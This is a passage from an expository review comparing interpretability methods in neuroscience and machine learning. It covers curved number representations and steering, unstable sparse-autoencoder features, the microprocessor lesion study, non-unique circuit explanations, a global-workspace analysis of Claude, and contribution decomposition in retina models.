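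A linear probe could tell the nine means apart in every layer, with an accuracy of 87% in the first and 99% in the last, but the direction for "a slightly higher mean" changes with the mean. When the researchers trained a probe to separate 300 from 350 and applied it to other neighbouring pairs, it became less accurate the further along the curve the pairs were, as in the example with the circle. The first probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model stores the mean along a single direction.

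The researchers steered activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. By the time the model's predictions had a mean of 500, they were much too spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100. The steering experiments with days of the week showed the same pattern, but here the side effect is simple to interpret as a change in the model's belief about the standard deviation.

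The output layer can't be the reason for the curve. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of the number $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{a term that is the same for every } x$$

The last term disappears when the model converts its scores to probabilities. With $\sigma$ fixed, the rest changes in direct proportion to $\mu$. If we ignore the step that rescales the final vector, a straight line of activations would therefore be enough in principle, but the model uses a curve.

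Straight-line steering might produce activations that correspond to an ordinary but less certain belief, although Sarfati and colleagues describe it as pushing activations away from normal ones. When they switched the incoming numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions also became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model evidently produces broad predictions in normal operation, whereas the team judged steering against distributions with a standard deviation of 100. They caution that their experiments concern numbers only, and that a continuous scale is harder to define for most of what language expresses.

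A direction can still be useful when information lies along a curve, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The direction can then predict small changes well but large ones badly. For a concept with only two values, such as whether a request is harmful, the average activations for the two values always define a line, and the question of curvature may not arise.

### Features that change between training runs

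Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features, but these may not be the directions the network really uses. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues to support the conclusion that the features are not a unique way to break up a network's activity. Hu and colleagues also report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders independently and found that individual features could be unstable while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

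A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder learns four features of length 1 that point along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another learns the same four turned by 45°. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane. The first needs one feature for the activation (3, 0) and two for (3, 3), while the second needs the reverse. Training favours the set that gives the lower total strength on the most common activations. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, the two sets do equally well on average, and which one is learned depends on the random starting point of training.

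A curved variable is therefore a natural source of unstable features, because a handful of directions can be placed around a curve in many equally good ways. When a researcher finds a feature that activates for "numbers near 400", another training run might have produced one for "numbers near 430". This change would undermine a claim that the network has a special variable for 400, but not claims about the plane or the curve. A reproducible subspace removes only one reason to think that a finding depends on the autoencoder and not the network, and doesn't show that later layers use that subspace.

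### Choosing between descriptions

Many of these descriptions can be true of the same activity. A circle lies in a plane, directions span the plane, and each direction is a weighted sum of units. The question of which one carries the information may have no answer until a researcher says what the description has to explain. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, directions or larger structures as a hypothesis, and testing it against descriptions at neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a selective unit can check whether the rest of the population could perform the same function without it, and one who finds a curve can check whether a few units would explain the behaviour just as well.

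Recordings alone can't show which description is right, since a flexible enough description will fit any set of activations. A better test is which description predicts the effects of interventions not used to construct it, with the fewest assumptions. In the model that Sarfati's team studied, each activation consists of 2,048 numbers. A straight line is defined by a starting point and a direction, which take 4,096 numbers, while a curve through the nine average activations takes 18,432. The curve should be preferred only if it predicts the effects of new interventions better than the line does, by enough to justify the extra numbers.

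As with the days of the week, steering through averages that the researchers measured directly isn't a fair test of this. A fairer test would leave out the averages for 450, 500 and 550, fit the curve to the remaining six, and use it to predict the model's output when its activation is moved to the missing positions. It would compare that prediction with two others made from the same data, one using a straight line and one using a rule that changes only the few units that vary most with the mean. Sarfati and colleagues did something similar with probes. They estimated a probe for one mean from the probes for its neighbours and found that it resembled the probe they had trained. They have not yet tested steering with the nearby averages left out.

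The comparison can also be made in brains, though more roughly. Ogando's team found that activating one or two V1 neurons that prefer an orientation shifted a decoder's estimate the opposite way from activating ten. If an orientation were just a direction in V1's population space, activating two should shift the estimate the same way as activating ten, only less. Barlow's account also fails to predict the reversal, because it treats the firing of those one or two neurons as evidence for their trigger feature. To predict it, a description has to include the inhibitory connections between the cells, whichever geometry it uses for their activity.

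## Checks on systems with known workings, and the limits of the brain comparison

Neuroscientists can't check whether neurons, directions or curves are the right description, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain works. Engineers know how their own machines work, so running the same methods on a machine shows how much of its workings the methods can recover.

### A microprocessor that plays video games

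In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. Jonas and Kording used this wiring to simulate the chip, then recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

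Electrical engineers can describe how the chip works in a few sentences. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual analyses of brain data would produce a similar description.

They first lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A neuroscientist who found this last group in a brain might conclude that some of its cells were specialized for a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

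No transistor specialises in a game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that every game can use. Suppose a lesion stops an adder from carrying digits. In binary, 2 + 1 is 10 + 01, which needs no carrying, so the damaged adder still gives the correct answer. But 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, and the adder now gives 0. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs the second sum while starting up, the carrying circuit will look specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion shows that the game depends on the circuit, but not what the circuit does. The actual lesions also held each transistor on, which is more like constant stimulation than silencing, so holding it off might have affected different games.

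Tuning curves were misleading too. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single smooth peak like that of a neuron in the visual cortex, but none of the five examples they show has any direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

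Other methods gave partly correct results. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but knowing about them explains little about how it computes. The researchers also tested whether past activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another. This test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

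### Whether a processor is a fair test

A brain isn't organised like a processor. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, and have far more inputs than transistors. Jonas and Kording accept this, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no noise, and they could record and change all of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

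The objection applies more strongly to some methods than to others. Many analyses of neural populations assume that similar stimuli produce similar activity, as they do when stripes turn slowly in front of an animal. A binary register breaks this assumption. The numbers 7 and 8 are 0111 and 1000, which differ in every digit, while 7 and 15 differ in only one. A method that does badly on such a code may still do well on neurons with broad, overlapping tuning curves. Lesioning single units is also a different test in the chip than in a brain, because 55% of the chip's transistors were essential for at least one game, while most brains can lose a single neuron without any visible effect.

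The experiments were also limited to the start of three games, and Jonas and Kording couldn't control which calculations the chip performed. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation. They also didn't try anything like an interchange intervention, such as copying a register's contents from one run to another just before an addition. This would change the sum by a predictable amount. But to try it, a researcher would first have to suspect that the chip had registers, and none of the analyses suggested that it did. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods are poor at generating the right hypothesis than that they are unable to test it.

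### Networks with a built-in answer

Artificial networks can provide a closer comparison. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that turns a short program, such as one for sorting tokens, into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which part of the network computes each variable. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to check an automatic method for finding the connections responsible for a behaviour, and the method found the right ones. But Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks tend to mix variables together, so a method should succeed on Tracr models but may still fail on trained ones.

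Another approach is to fix what a network must compute and let training determine how. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network learned both features perfectly, including on new inputs, and each feature controlled one output. A researcher might expect the last layer before the outputs to represent the two features about equally strongly.

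In a network described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in one layer and a hard feature for only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but could only guess the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature.

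The hard feature was just as important to the network's output as the easy one. Suppose the easy feature has a strength of $a$ or $-a$ along one direction, and the hard feature has a strength of $b$ or $-b$ along another. Their variances are $a^2$ and $b^2$, so a tenfold difference in variance means that $a$ is about 3.2 times $b$. An output weight about 3.2 times as large on the hard feature cancels the difference. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by steering that the network used both features. Pushing the activation along either feature's direction could reverse every answer about that feature without changing the answers about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

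The bias had two main causes. One was that the network learned the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The other was that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "at least one but not both", or by checking for each input without the other. Different solutions produce different activity, and measuring only the activity related to the final answer misses much of it. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the activity related to every combination of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

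The same bias distorts comparisons between systems. In a representational similarity analysis, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more like networks trained on easy features than like others trained on the same hard features. If brains have a similar bias, an AI model's activity could match brain activity well mainly because both strongly represent a few simple features. Researchers can't simply correct for the bias, because its direction varies and was reversed in some image-recognition networks.

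Homomorphic encryption shows how hard it can be to infer a system's computation from its activity. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate step is correct but looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that brains work this way. Encrypted calculation is usually very slow, which may be one reason real systems use formats that are easier to decode.

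Interventions help with these problems only after a researcher has chosen something to change. If she searches the directions with the most variance, she will find the easy feature and confirm that it affects the output, and she may stop there. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that unexplained behaviour reveals what is missing. In their network, no change to the easy feature would account for the second output. In an animal or a chatbot, it is much harder to know when the description is complete.

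### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a researcher knows exactly what function a network computes, the network's activity can be consistent with more than one explanation of how it computes it. For example, suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, and its output is $3h_1 - 4h_2$.

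| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One explanation is that $h_1$ detects "at least one", $h_2$ detects "both", and the output is "at least one" but not "both". But swapping the labels fits the table just as well, if we count $h_1$ as "on" only when it reaches 2 and $h_2$ as "on" whenever it is above 0.

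An interchange intervention can distinguish these two explanations. It keeps both inputs at 0 but gives $h_1$ the value it has when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 6, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. The first explanation predicts this result, because the network now has "at least one" without "both", while the second predicts 0.

Such tests sometimes leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a search through a network trained on the same task, with two hidden layers of three units each. 85 of its sub-networks could do the task perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates. The researchers also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to parts of the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one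 for each algorithm.

The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700 as each hidden layer grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks did not clearly reduce it further.

Some of these explanations may differ in ways that hardly matter. If one layer copies a variable from the layer before, a researcher can swap the variable successfully in either layer. Two sub-networks also count as separate explanations if they differ only by an extra connection that does no harm. But such minor differences can't account for all the explanations, since two different algorithms passed the same test.

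One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets researchers control it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a model's answers. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the model will do in untested situations, where two explanations that agree so far may make different predictions.

Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Current methods often ignore the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out, and the paper suggests requiring researchers to show that those parts make no difference. It also discusses choosing the simplest explanation, but that didn't narrow the options to one in these experiments. A unique explanation may not always exist. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities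 but make identical predictions.

The networks were tiny, and nobody can search a language model this thoroughly. Larger models perform many more tasks, which may rule out more explanations, but they also have many more parts that could fit an explanation. The problem could therefore be less or more severe in larger models.

### Principles from both fields

Hu and colleagues propose six principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, based on mistakes and corrections in both neuroscience and AI research. Put as questions, they are:

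| Question | A result that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| How much does the finding depend on the measurement? | Patching results can change with how researchers alter the input and score the output |
| Is this the right level of description? | Prefrontal activity can reveal a task's features even without the individually selective neurons |
| Does the system use the information? | Only some brain areas that distinguish categories predict how fast people categorise |
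| What does the component do, apart from having an effect? | Silencing a song area in finches disrupts singing, but destroying it has only a temporary effect |
| How do the components depend on one another? | Silencing one side of a mouse's premotor cortex leaves a memory that the other side can restore |
| What stays the same across conditions and networks? | In language models, different components can take over the same algorithm during training |

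Hu and colleagues don't intend the list as a fixed sequence. After answering the last question, a researcher may return to the second, for example if an algorithm turns out to be more stable than the units that carry it out.

The microprocessor example suggests that the principles are more useful for rejecting a poor explanation than for thinking of a good one. Asking whether the chip used its apparent tuning to brightness would have shown that the tuning was a by-product. Asking what a "Donkey Kong transistor" did, beyond the fact that the game stopped without it, would have prevented another mistake. But none of the principles would have led a researcher to the idea of a register. Hu and colleagues illustrate the six principles with separate studies instead of following one mechanism through all of them, so it isn't clear how often a researcher could satisfy all six.

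A mechanism found in an artificial network is only a hypothesis about a brain, and needs independent evidence from the brain. The same caution applies when researchers look for the counterpart of a brain theory in an artificial network.

### A theory of consciousness applied to Claude

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* is a commentary on such a case, which Anthropic invited from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory of the global neuronal workspace. According to this theory, specialised circuits carry out most of the brain's processing unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when a network of neurons with long-range connections makes the information available to many of these circuits at once. Anthropic's researchers had argued that the J-space, the small part of Claude's activity that their Jacobian lens relates to words, plays a similar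 role. They ran further experiments in response to early versions of the commentary.

Dehaene and Naccache accept much of the comparison. Claude can report what is in the J-space, many parts of the model can use it, and it matters more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks such as continuing a text in Spanish. Claude's ability to report the contents follows partly from how the lens works. The other two similarities are more informative because the method didn't guarantee them.

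They were less convinced that information enters the J-space in the same way it enters the brain's workspace. In people, a stimulus near the limit of perception either sets off widespread, lasting activity about a quarter of a second later or quickly fades. They call this effect ignition. To test for it in a model, they suggest showing it images of increasing contrast and looking at individual runs. With ignition, half the runs at the threshold should have full activity and half almost none, whereas gradual entry would produce about half the activity in every run. The average across runs would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

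Later analyses found something like ignition in Claude. When the evidence was ambiguous, Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, and the J-space then switched abruptly to one interpretation. But a network that has to commit to one answer might do the same without a workspace. A stronger test is whether one concept keeps another out. Holding a concept in mind made Claude worse at arithmetic, but only moderately.

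The J-space can hold about 25 word-like concepts at once, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. However, many of those concepts are facets of the same idea, and a later count found only about six distinct ideas across all the layers. Other differences are harder to dismiss. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. Loops between brain areas keep information active, whereas Claude processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The words it produces do become input for the next pass. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

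The theory was most useful as a source of experiments. One was based on a test in which people must avoid an obvious response. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept from the early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one. Those layers therefore help Claude hold back an answer, and this finding is useful whether or not Claude has anything like consciousness.

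Dehaene and Naccache think that consciousness consists in having the right functional organisation, so for them these similarities count in favour of Claude being conscious. They acknowledge that someone certain that Claude has no experiences could instead treat a workspace in Claude as evidence against the theory. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every result.

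### From artificial networks to the retina

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, took a method in the other direction. They use a sparse autoencoder, but they apply it to each unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation. If $h$ is the vector of a layer's activations and $y$ is the output, the contribution of unit $j$, measured from a baseline of zero, is

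$$C_j = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}(\alpha h)\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the unit's effect on the output as the whole layer's activity grows from zero to its actual level. The units' contributions add up to the total change in the output. Suppose the output is the product of two units that both have the value 1. The integral attributes half of the output to each unit, whereas patching attributes the whole output to each.

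A unit that is very active but has no effect on the output contributes nothing. Measuring contributions should also reduce the bias towards simple features, because a large output weight can make up for weak activity, though Melander and colleagues didn't test this.

The autoencoder then finds groups of units that tend to contribute together. The researchers used these groups to choose which units to remove from a network that classifies photographs. Removing 2% of the channels (sets of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image) made the network much worse at recognising black widow spiders but had little effect on other categories. Across all 1,000 categories, choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing by their activations.

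They next analysed networks trained to predict the responses of 4 to 17 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the retina to the brain. Earlier work had found that units inside these networks behaved much like real interneurons, the cells that process signals within the retina, even though the networks weren't trained on interneuron recordings. In the model, different groups of interneurons drove the same ganglion cell at different moments, and the pattern of light the cell was most sensitive to changed with them. Sometimes the pattern was a spot with an opposing surround, and sometimes it had a particular orientation. A single average receptive field would blur these patterns together.

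The contributions are causal effects in the model, not in the retina. Another network might predict the same ganglion cells equally well with different interneurons, and the model's interneurons are only correlated with real ones. To test the prediction, an experimenter could change the activity of one group of real interneurons while recording from a ganglion cell. If the model is right, the cell's preferred pattern should change mainly when that group drives the cell in the model.
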